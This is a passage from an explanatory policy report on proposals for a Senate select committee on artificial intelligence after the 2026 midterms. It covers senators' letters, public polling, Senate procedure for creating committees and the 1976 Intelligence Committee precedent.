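# The Proposal for a Senate Select Committee on AI after the November 2026 Midterms

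## The November 2026 election and the AI question before Senate Democrats

The proposed Senate select committee on artificial intelligence would work only on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In a letter of November 19, Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to consider such a committee alongside new AI laws (Hickenlooper 2026). As of December 6, 2026, the Senate has not created it. Other Democrats favor different arrangements, and the choice will fall to the 120th Congress, which convenes in January 2027.

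Congress does most of its detailed work in committees. A standing committee, such as Commerce or Judiciary, is permanent, covers a fixed subject area and can send bills to the full chamber. A select committee is created by a single chamber for a particular subject, often for a limited time, and its founding resolution sets its powers. A joint committee has members from both the House and the Senate.

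The senators of the larger party choose the majority leader, who largely decides which bills and resolutions reach the Senate floor, and when. This control comes from the custom that the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first when several senators want to speak. The leader also has a large say in which committees the party's senators sit on. Creating a committee takes a vote of the Senate, but a proposal for one is unlikely to pass if the leader will not make time for it.

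### Pressure on Congress before the vote

Some senators wanted action on AI well before the election. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, before Hickenlooper's letter and while Republicans still controlled the Senate, Sen. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported his argument that Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy.

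By then, a large majority of the public supported AI safeguards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 91 percent considered national guardrails for AI important, with 74 percent rating them very important and 17 percent somewhat important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Because the wording included this tradeoff, the 86 percent is harder to dismiss as support for a proposal with no downside, though it leaves open who would set the standards.

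The same survey found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

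A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC had similar results a week later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

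In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of respondents disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI. But Democrats had not gained from this, because few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Hickenlooper later presented AI as an issue on which Democrats could still earn voters' trust, and the poll suggests he was right that they did not yet have it.

### The result on November 3

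Republicans went into the election with 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47. On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported that Democrats had gained four seats, enough for a majority of at least 51 to 49. By November 5, Democrats led 54 to 44, with Mississippi and Alaska still undecided, according to *The End of an Era* (2026), a post on the election site Electoral-vote.com.

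The next seat to flip was in Mississippi, where the AP projected on November 11 that Scott Colom had beaten the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, who conceded. ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) reported that Colom led by about 4,700 votes and counted the seat as the Democrats' eighth pickup. The ninth was Alaska, which the AP called for Mary Peltola on November 17. Hanson (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that her win brought the Democratic total to 56. That total includes two non-Democrats who caucus with the party, one of them Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

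Besides Alaska and Mississippi, the seats that changed hands included Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Democrats had long ago stopped expecting to win several of these states, and the new senators from those states may not share coastal Democrats' views on how strictly to regulate an industry.

Two days after the Alaska race was called, Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats "could" hold as many as 56 seats. He did not explain why he wrote "could", but it was probably because Alaska's result was still unofficial. The state aimed to certify it on November 25, and a lawsuit was pending. A second Dan Sullivan, a retired teacher, had appeared on the ballot alongside the Republican incumbent of the same name. The Justice Department had sued to block certification if the senator lost but would have won with the teacher's votes. A federal judge dismissed the suit on November 1, and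 the department appealed.

The case looks weak on the numbers in Hanson's report. Peltola had 144,302 votes, Senator Sullivan 131,844 and the other Sullivan 4,760, so the two Sullivans together would still have trailed her by about 7,700. Fifty-six seats is therefore the sensible figure to use. That is a comfortable majority, but four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

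Democrats also won the House, where Hakeem Jeffries of New York is the incoming speaker. Even Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chaired the House Republicans' campaign committee, lost his seat. The new majorities take over on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they will then have subpoena power. Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies whether or not the Senate creates a new committee.

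### How far AI moved votes

Hickenlooper listed affordability, accountability and AI safety as the three priorities on which voters would judge the party. The evidence that voters cared about AI is good, but most of it is about data centers, the large computing sites where AI systems run.

Democrats and commentators most often cite NBC's exit poll. In it, 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87 percent called them a factor of some kind, according to *NBC exit poll*, a report in the data center trade publication DCD. The responses leaned heavily toward Democrats. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their own community.

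Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at an AI policy advocacy group, describe the 56 percent as voters moved by "AI and data centers". DCD describes the result as being about AI data centers, a much narrower subject. A voter angry about an electricity bill could give that answer without having a view on whether the government should test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported similar results from its own exit polls. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. NBC and CBS have used shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so this may not be independent confirmation. CBS also found that large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a local data center. Most voters who opposed one backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too.

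These results are compatible with an NBC poll taken before the election, in which only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. A voter can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that a plurality in the NBC poll put the cost of living first, and that fear of higher power prices is the main complaint about data centers, so some of the anger about data centers may already have been counted under the cost of living. The article also acknowledges that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which weakens its headline claim. Its explanation, which is plausible but a guess, is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, leaving little to campaign on.

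The local results are less ambiguous. Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Lundry, who built a tracker for the measures, found that the restrictive side averaged 76 percent when the ballot language used the words "data center" and 64 percent when it did not. Lundry still concludes that this "wasn't an AI election" but an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see.

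The congressional results are weaker evidence of what voters thought about AI policy. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were AI "boosters". But Republicans as a group scored on the booster side on data centers, so heavy Republican losses would have produced a similar list whatever voters thought about AI. South Carolina is better evidence, because the winner, Annie Andrews, ran ads attacking the Republican incumbent as "Data Center Darline".

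In Newsweek's scores, the two parties' average positions were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's stance only on data centers, the issue that moved votes in November. A select committee would presumably spend its time on matters that divide the parties less, such as safety testing and security risks. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls are better evidence of public support on those matters than the election is.

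### The contest for majority leader

Schumer had led the Senate Democrats since 2017 and expected to continue. Van Hollen announced a challenge on November 12. "In this election, the American people called for change," he said in a statement (Hunter and Green, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen to challenge Schumer for Senate majority leader*), and he argued that answering the call required new leadership. Schumer's allies saw the results as a reason to keep him. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who ran the party's Senate campaign arm, credited him with winning back the chamber (Radcliffe, 2026, *Chuck Schumer faces Senate majority challenge from Van Hollen*).

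The contest gave individual senators an unusual chance to extract commitments. Hickenlooper wrote to both men on November 19 that the next leader should have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how best to establish guardrails quickly in the new Congress. According to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026), Van Hollen replied on November 23 with a plan that included a joint House-Senate committee instead of Hickenlooper's select committee.

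The caucus voted by secret ballot on December 1 in the first contested election for Senate Democratic leader in more than three decades. Schumer won 38 to 12, according to two sources cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The caucus has 56 members, and ABC could not establish whether the other six senators were absent or abstained.

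MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), an AP story, traces the division to a wish for a younger and more dynamic messenger and frustration at how few leadership posts had opened up during Schumer's long tenure. Some senators held back public support while they negotiated over committee assignments. The vote therefore should not be read as a decision for a select committee or against a joint one. It did settle that the committee now needs the consent of Schumer rather than Van Hollen, who had given Hickenlooper the more detailed public answer but will not control the floor.

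### The courses on offer

Senate Democrats had four courses in front of them at the start of December:

- A select committee of the Senate, as Hickenlooper and Luján propose.
- A joint committee with the House. Van Hollen supports one, and so does Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, whose model is the committee that Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).
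- The existing committees, which would keep AI within their present jurisdictions and use their oversight powers harder.
- Legislation first. Hawley and Blumenthal were already asking for a vote on a finished bill in September. Sanders wants Congress to go further and pause the development of advanced AI.

A senator can support more than one of these. Van Hollen's plan combined bills, a joint committee and a bigger role for the existing committees, while Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could "complement" the others. The disagreement is mostly about what should come first and whether any new body should take power over AI bills from the committees that have it now.

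## How the Senate creates a select committee and what powers it can have

In the November letter, Hickenlooper asked for a committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI, but gave no details of its design. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had been a little more specific in an earlier letter to Schumer and the Republican leader, John Thune. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a release from his office that Targeted News Service dates to September 9, describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations". Most of the design is still open, and the committee's strength would depend largely on the text of the resolution that creates it.

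### From resolution to working committee

A senator starts the process by submitting a simple resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties*, a guide from Congress's own research office, explains that simple resolutions concern one chamber's internal affairs and do not make law. The House and President Trump would therefore have no say. (A joint committee takes a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must adopt.)

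The resolution normally goes next to the Committee on Rules and Administration, which handles the Senate's own organization. In 2019, as minority leader, Schumer submitted a resolution for a select committee on the climate crisis, and it was referred to Rules, according to the U.S. Senate's record of proceedings. The Republican-controlled Senate never adopted it. In 2027 Democrats will have a majority on Rules, so the committee is unlikely to block an AI proposal, but its members could heavily rewrite it.

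A simple majority can adopt the resolution on the floor, so Democrats could do it alone. Reaching that vote is harder, because senators may debate a resolution for as long as they like unless the Senate invokes cloture, the procedure for ending debate, which takes 60 votes under Senate Rule XXII. Opponents can also filibuster twice, first on the motion to take up the resolution and then on the resolution itself. Even if every Democrat voted for cloture, Schumer would need four Republicans.

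He would need more votes if the resolution amended the Senate's standing rules, since cloture then takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Careful drafting should avoid this. The Senate has changed committees' jurisdictions through freestanding resolutions before. According to a footnote in its *Standing Rules of the Senate*, a 2004 resolution modified the Budget Committee's jurisdiction without amending the rules.

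The easiest way around a filibuster is a deal between the party leaders in January, when the new Congress fills its committees. Each party approves its own assignments, and the Senate then adopts them through simple resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2022). The leaders negotiate committee sizes and party ratios beforehand, and the Senate usually approves the result by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objects. Schumer and Thune could include an AI committee in the same deal.

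But Republicans would also have leverage in that negotiation. When control of the Senate changes, the old chairs can stay in place until the Senate adopts new committee assignments. In 2021, with the chamber split 50–50, a dispute over the filibuster delayed the handover until February 3. If Republicans threatened a similar delay over an AI committee, Schumer might well drop the proposed committee to get the others working.

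The Senate can create a select committee in less than a week, as it did in 1975. On January 21, Sen. John Pastore proposed a temporary select committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. Senate Democrats endorsed it 45 to 7, and the full Senate approved it 88 to 4 on January 27 (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The panel, usually called the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, could investigate but could not report bills, so it took no bills away from the standing committees.

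Once the Senate has created a committee, it still has to appoint the members and fund their work. For example, the Special Committee on Aging's spending resolution for 2025 went to the Rules Committee on February 6, and on February 27 the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to a resolution covering spending by Senate committees, according to the bill-tracking site Legilist. Opponents who had failed to stop an AI committee could still try to limit its work by keeping its budget small.

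### What the resolution has to settle

Calling a committee "select" does little to determine its powers. *Riddick's Senate Procedure*, the manual of precedents published by the GPO, the government's printer, treats select and special committees as practically indistinguishable. The Senate has given several of these committees limited authority over legislation.

The committee's subject area determines how many disputes it will have with other committees. A committee on all of AI could claim bills about medical software, school apps and weapons. A committee on frontier AI would have fewer disputes, but it could not properly cover much of what Gallego wants it to study, including workers, children, elections and energy demand.

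**Legislative authority.** Legislative authority lets a select committee receive a bill, amend it and send it to the full Senate. Without it, the committee can publish recommendations but has to persuade a standing committee to act on them. Robert Morgan, a North Carolina Democrat who had served on the Church Committee, told the Senate in 1976 that investigators without power over bills or money are mostly ignored. The Rules Committee's majority disagreed, because the Watergate and Church committees had exposed serious abuses without either power.

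The resolution determines whether the committee can issue subpoenas and who controls them. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but as The Next Web pointed out, the minority could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. The Senate could require the chair and vice chair to agree on each subpoena, which would make Republicans more willing to support the committee but also let them block a subpoena to protect a witness.

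**Classified material.** The government holds some of the most useful evidence about frontier models. In August, Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats pressed the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Warner's office. If the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee struggles to get answers, a new committee would too. It would at least need cleared staff, secure rooms and a rule for what it may publish.

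If the Intelligence Committee votes to release classified information that the executive branch wants kept secret, the president has five days to object personally and in writing. The committee can then take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in public. An AI committee without a similar procedure would have little recourse if the administration classified an alarming test result.

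**Trade secrets.** In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what the leading models can do. Companies will be reluctant to provide that insight in public. Senate Rule 26.5(b) lets a committee close its meetings on a subject for up to 14 days to protect commercial secrets, but only if a law requires confidentiality, or if the government obtained the information "on a confidential basis" and disclosure would unduly harm the company's competitive position. Unpublished safety tests would probably qualify if a company shared them voluntarily, but it is less clear that they would if the committee had to subpoena them.

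The select committee's party ratio determines how many of its own members the majority can lose and still win a vote. Reserving seats for members of other committees brings in people who know the subject and reassures the chairs who are giving up some authority over it. It also puts those chairs' allies on the new committee, where they can slow its work.

Senators on an AI committee would depend heavily on technical staff. The Intelligence Committee may hire consultants and borrow staff from federal agencies. With the same authority, an AI committee could borrow government employees who test AI models, but only with their agency's consent, which the administration could refuse.

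An end date forces a committee to finish its report. But reluctant witnesses then know how long they have to hold out, and the staff disperse when the date arrives. A committee without an end date can follow a subject for decades. The Special Committee on Aging has done so under a 1977 resolution, which the U.S. Senate's *Authority and Rules of Senate Committees* still lists.

### The Select Committee on Intelligence, 1976

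The Senate created its best-known select committee with S. Res. 400, after more than twenty years of failed attempts to create one like it. In 1956 it rejected a joint committee on intelligence by 59 votes to 27, and twelve of the original cosponsors voted no. Ten years later the Foreign Relations Committee sent the floor a resolution to create a Senate intelligence committee. Richard Russell, the chairman of Armed Services, objected that Senate rules gave his committee jurisdiction. The Senate agreed, 61 to 28, and sent the resolution to Armed Services, which did not act on it.

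Scandal changed the politics of intelligence oversight. The Church Committee investigated CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, FBI harassment of dissidents, the National Security Agency's monitoring of Americans' international communications, and drug experiments on people without their knowledge. It concluded that Congress had failed to use its authority over the agencies and recommended a permanent oversight committee.

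Even then, the existing committees fought over what they would lose. Kaiser counts five versions of the resolution:

- The Government Operations Committee voted unanimously for a permanent committee with authority over bills and budgets.
- The Judiciary Committee wanted to strike out the FBI, which it oversaw.
- The Rules Committee amended the proposal so that committees would share bills, but never reported that version to the floor.
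- It then voted 5 to 4 for a panel with subpoenas and no power over legislation. The four dissenters thought this too weak, and warned that the method of choosing members would make the panel an extension of the committees that had done the job before.
- A bipartisan group that included both party leaders produced a compromise, which Howard Cannon, the Rules chairman, introduced on May 12 with 27 cosponsors.

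The Senate accepted ten amendments to the compromise and adopted it on May 19, by 72 votes to 22.

The compromise gave the new committee sole authority over bills on the CIA and its director, and shared authority over the intelligence work of the Defense Department, the State Department and the FBI. Other committees kept the right to study intelligence activities that affected their own subjects.

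Under the current text, which the Senate Intelligence Committee publishes with its rules, the chair of any standing committee with a claim to part of a bill can ask to see it after the Intelligence Committee reports it. The standing committee then has 10 days to act, counting only days when the Senate is in session, and either party leader can request 5 more. If it does not act in time, it automatically loses the bill. It can propose amendments but cannot alter the text itself. The Intelligence Committee has the same right over other committees' bills. No other committee can ask for bills on the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence.

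The membership rules protect both the older committees and the minority party. S. Res. 400 provides for up to 15 members. Two come from each of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, split evenly between the parties. Up to seven more come from the Senate at large, and the majority gets one more of these seats than the minority, for an overall split of 8 to 7. The Senate has since enlarged the committee, which has 17 members in the current Congress, nine Republicans and eight Democrats. The majority leader picks the chair, and the minority leader picks a vice chair, who runs the committee when the chair is away. The vice chair also controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff.

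The committee still uses its legislative powers. In 2026 it reported a nominee for director of the National Security Agency in February and an intelligence funding bill in May, according to govinfo's *Committee on Intelligence (Senate, Select)*, an index to the Congressional Record. Its control over nominations and annual budgets gives the agencies a strong reason to cooperate.

### The same choices applied to AI

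Hickenlooper's letter specifies none of this, so the two designs below are illustrations. One borrows from the Church Committee and the other from S. Res. 400.

| Choice | Panel that only investigates | Panel that can report bills |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All of AI | Frontier AI, with a written definition |
| Bills | Recommends them to standing committees | Receives and reports them, and shares them under deadlines |
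| Subpoenas | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets | Cleared staff and closed sessions | The same, plus a procedure for releasing classified findings |
| Seats | 11, split 6 to 5 | 15, split 8 to 7, with 8 reserved for members of committees that share its bills |
| Staff money | Chair and vice chair agree on hiring | At least 40 percent under the vice chair |
| End date | On delivery of a final report | None |

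Suppose a senator introduces a bill requiring third-party evaluation of frontier models, one of the policies Hickenlooper wants. If the AI committee can only investigate, the bill goes to a standing committee, most likely Commerce. The AI committee can still subpoena test results, question executives and publish a report recommending the bill. The Commerce chair may welcome the help, or may prefer a different bill and ignore the report.

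If the AI committee can report bills, it holds the hearings, amends the text and votes on it. Commerce can then ask to consider the bill, but for at most 15 session days, which is usually about a month of calendar time. After that the bill is ready for the floor even if Commerce objects. Opponents could still filibuster it there, and the committee has no formal power to stop them.

Power over bills would matter more for an AI committee than it did for the intelligence committee. The CIA needs Congress to approve its budget, while AI companies raise their own money and do not need the Senate to confirm their executives. A Senate resolution is not a law, so it cannot require a company to report on its models. Even S. Res. 400 only expresses the Senate's opinion that agencies should keep the committee informed. An AI committee that wanted regular reports from companies, rather than just whatever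 it could subpoena, would need their goodwill or a new statute. Only the second design would let the committee send a bill for that statute to the floor.

Gallego seems to want a committee with legislative authority. The recommendations in the September letter could come from either kind of panel, but The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in a November interview the senator described a single committee that could write laws within six months, which would require that authority. The schedule looks optimistic, since in 1976 the Senate took almost four months, from the first hearings to the final vote, just to decide the Intelligence Committee's powers.

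The investigative panel would be much easier to create, because no committee chair would have to give up any bills. The party ratio need not be an obstacle to either design. Democrats will hold 56 percent of the Senate, or 8.4 seats on a committee of 15, so offering Republicans an 8–7 split would concede very little. Giving them a vice chair with a substantial budget would be a bigger concession and probably a more persuasive one.

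Schumer could also follow the 1970s sequence and start with a temporary investigation, postponing the fight over bills until there were findings to justify it. That would be slow. The Church Committee took 15 months to issue its final report, and an AI panel that began in January 2027 and took as long would finish in April 2028, during the presidential primaries.

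## The case for a Senate select committee on AI

Hickenlooper, Gallego and Luján all complain that AI is changing faster than the Senate can respond, but they want a committee for somewhat different reasons. Gallego blames the way the Senate divides its work, Luján wants a panel to coordinate policy, and Hickenlooper puts the most weight on public attention. His argument about attention best fits the recent history of AI bills, but he also presents the committee as a way to help Democrats, which could lose it Republican votes.

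### Hickenlooper's letter

The letter of November 19 went to two candidates at a good moment to ask them for promises on AI, because both needed votes and Hickenlooper had not yet committed his. Two days earlier, *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question* (Frank and Scribner, 2026) reported that neither of the state's senators would commit to Schumer. On the day of the letter, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reported that Van Hollen was making AI regulation a key part of his campaign.

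Hickenlooper opens by accusing the Senate of "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He gives no examples of the delay, although he could have cited one of his own bills. He then tells the candidates that Democrats have a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to show that they can deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

He never defines the three priorities, but AI is part of each. Affordability includes the energy bills that families fear will rise. Accountability covers rules for AI companies, but it may also refer to the Trump administration, since he complains about "two years of unchecked chaos" shortly after using the word. On safety, he writes that experts see a growing risk of a catastrophic incident in the short term. He also mentions young people who cannot find a first job and farmers who are losing water to data centers. Most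 of these are everyday grievances that appeared in the exit polls, and only the warning about catastrophe is mainly about frontier AI.

Hickenlooper wants the next leader to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". The plan would support third-party evaluation, reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set rules that hold companies accountable. He also wants the Senate to examine how to promote competition and open-source AI, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind more capable ones.

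No leader can turn that list into law on day one, but the Senate can create a committee without the House or the president. This is probably the best practical reason for putting a committee in a day-one plan, though Hickenlooper does not make this argument. The committee could keep working even if Trump vetoed every AI bill that Congress passed in 2027.

Only two sentences of the letter describe the committee, and both are tentative. The Senate "should consider" a committee with "the power and resources" to help it keep pace, and this committee "could complement" the other relevant committees. "Complement" will reassure committee chairs who worry about losing bills, but "power" may suggest to them that they would lose some. Both words could describe a panel with subpoena power but no authority over legislation, or one that shares authority over bills with Commerce. The vagueness helps Hickenlooper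 while he is looking for allies, but whoever drafts the resolution will have to decide whether the committee can handle legislation.

He is clearer about the committee's effect on public attention, saying it would shine "an even brighter, constant spotlight on AI". Standing committees also hold AI hearings, but they then return to their other work, which for Commerce includes aviation, fisheries and telecommunications. A committee that covered only AI would have to keep producing material on it, and reporters would know where to find it.

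### The September proposals

Before the election, Gallego and Luján each asked the leaders of both parties for a select committee. In early September, Gallego wrote to Schumer and to Thune, then the majority leader, asking that the committee start work at the beginning of the next Congress. Nobody knew yet which party would control the Senate by then, so he was proposing a committee that a Republican might chair. That makes his call for bipartisan leadership more convincing than if he had made it after the Democrats won.

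The occasion was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that the industry was rushing to build systems that can improve themselves and could destroy humanity. According to Sen. Gallego's office, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, responded by putting the chance that AI destroys humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026), a post on a liberal politics site, gives a slightly different version, in which Hubinger was describing what the industry "earnestly believes". Either version is striking coming from someone in Hubinger's position, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

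Gallego described the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, citing faster drug discovery and an estimate that AI could raise global GDP by as much as 7 percent over ten years. He wrote that Congress need not settle experts' disagreements about "timelines or probabilities" before responding. This is a good argument for a committee in particular, because even a senator who thinks Hubinger is wildly wrong can vote to investigate, while voting to ban a line of research requires much more agreement about the danger.

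The committee he described would have a long list of tasks:

- hold hearings on national security concerns
- respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy
- assess the risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure
- examine AI's demands for energy and infrastructure
- study how the United States can set safeguards and still lead in AI development

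His language became more dramatic over the following days. "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose," he said in a message that Blog for Arizona quoted on September 18. He wanted to bring "experts, skeptics, regulators, and government" into one effort centered on the select committee.

By late November Gallego had also settled on several policies. In the interview where he said a select committee could write laws within six months, he called for a ban on AI that teaches itself, safety tests before new models come out, and an agreement with China and Russia modeled on arms control treaties, The Phoenix Focal reported. He described this as a middle path between having no limits on AI and halting it. Since he already knows which policies he wants, he seems to want a committee mainly as a faster route to legislation.

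Luján also wrote to Thune and Schumer to call for a dedicated panel, his office announced on September 28, according to Targeted News Service. He argued that AI is outpacing both the laws Congress has passed and the way it conducts oversight, Keith reported the next day.

Luján and Hickenlooper have worked together on AI since at least 2023, when both were members of the Commerce Committee and introduced a bill to promote AI innovation and make higher-risk uses of AI more transparent and accountable (*Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). Commerce would probably lose the most if a select committee took over AI bills. Senators usually defend their own committees' jurisdiction, so support from two senators with experience on Commerce is some evidence in favor of a new panel, though they may also hope to sit on it.

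### How the proposals differ

| | Gallego | Luján | Hickenlooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Thune and Schumer | Thune and Schumer | Schumer and Van Hollen |
| Purpose | Recommend laws (September) or write them within six months (November) | Coordinate AI policy and help Congress keep pace | Help the Senate keep pace and hold public attention |
| Republicans' role | Members and leaders from both parties | Bipartisan committee | Not mentioned |
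| Subjects | Security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, energy and more | AI policy in general | AI in general |
| Powers | Subpoenas, plus authority over bills if it is to write laws | A coordinating role | "Power and resources" |

Gallego's proposal is the most developed, but its parts do not fit together very well. Six months is short for the five tasks on the September list, since taking them one at a time would allow about five weeks each, including drafting. The committee could work on several at once, or narrow the list to the safety rules Gallego now wants most. A narrower committee would finish sooner, but it would not address most of the social and economic questions. Gallego also does not say what "bipartisan leadership" means. Two equal co-chairs could block each other, while a chair with a vice chair would leave the majority in charge.

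Luján's idea of coordination could mean a panel that tracks AI bills and encourages committee chairs not to duplicate each other's work. Nobody would object to that, but it might not change much. It could also mean a panel with the power to decide which committee handles which bill. That would matter a great deal, and the chairs would resist it.

Hickenlooper's letter leaves almost everything about the committee open, including whether it would have subpoena power, how long it would last and whether Republicans would share in running it. That is reasonable for a letter asking two candidates for their plans, but it means that senators who say they agree with him have so far agreed to few specifics.

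### Does the Senate's structure explain the delay?

Put together, the three proposals depend on four claims:

1. AI policy cuts across the existing committees.
2. Expertise on AI is scattered among them.
3. The technology moves faster than the legislative calendar.
4. A committee with its own staff would fix this.

The sponsors have good evidence that AI falls under the jurisdiction of many committees. Gallego's list alone would involve at least half a dozen, and in the November interview he complained that one committee handles jobs and another handles taxes. Schumer faced the same problem as majority leader in 2024. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* describes a meeting at which he urged the chairs to report bills on subjects including access to AI, bias, deepfakes and the protection of workers.

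AI falls under several committees, but not every AI bill does. Hickenlooper's first request in the day-one plan is for third-party evaluation, and divided jurisdiction did not keep his bill on it from getting through committee. The VET AI Act would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for outside evaluators who check how companies build and test their AI systems. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, and Hickenlooper later had to introduce it again, according to his office.

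Other bills had a similar experience. *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), posted by the software trade association SIIA, lists several that had cleared committees by November 2024. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers computing power to study new models, had passed committees in both chambers. Senate Commerce had recommended the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose sponsors started again with a new version in February 2026, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office in *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026).

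This record is much stronger evidence that Congress is slow than anything in Hickenlooper's letter. It also suggests that these bills stalled after the committees had finished with them. If so, Gallego's explanation has a serious problem, because a select committee that can report bills would add another place to approve legislation when the bills lack floor time, votes or interest from the leadership.

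This objection does not defeat the case for a select committee, because the bills that got through were fairly mild, dealing with research, standards and guidelines. A bill that required companies to pass safety tests, or that banned a kind of research, would meet much stronger opposition in committee, and senators would have to answer difficult technical questions about what to test and who should do it. Specialist staff could help a lot with those questions. We cannot tell from the earlier bills how the existing committees would handle something that contentious.

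The claim that expertise is scattered is plausible but thinly supported. Hickenlooper asks for resources without saying what the Senate lacks. According to The Phoenix Focal, Gallego rejects the popular explanation that senators are too old to understand technology and blames the Senate as an institution. He may be right, but this is only an assertion. Better evidence would include a count of committee aides with technical training, or examples of committees repeating each other's work or missing something important because no one had time to follow it.

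Both senators rely on expert warnings about how fast AI is advancing. These warnings give the Senate a reason to hurry, but they do not show that a new committee is the quickest way to act. Even on Gallego's optimistic schedule, a committee that began work in January would not produce a bill until the summer of 2027. The bill would then have to pass the full Senate and the House and go to the president. Senators who think the danger is only months away may prefer to start with an existing bill.

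Neither Hickenlooper nor Gallego gives evidence that a dedicated staff would solve the problem. The best test is how earlier special-purpose committees performed. Hickenlooper's argument about attention depends less on whether a dedicated staff would work. If AI bills die because other business crowds them out, a committee that keeps holding hearings and making headlines would make them harder to ignore.

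Even this argument has a weak point, because the leader who would have to find floor time for the committee's resolution also decides when AI bills get a vote. If Schumer wants those votes, he can schedule them without the attention a committee would bring. That attention would be most useful for winning over undecided or opposed senators, and the votes Democrats lack are Republican ones.

### The risk of presenting the committee as a Democratic asset

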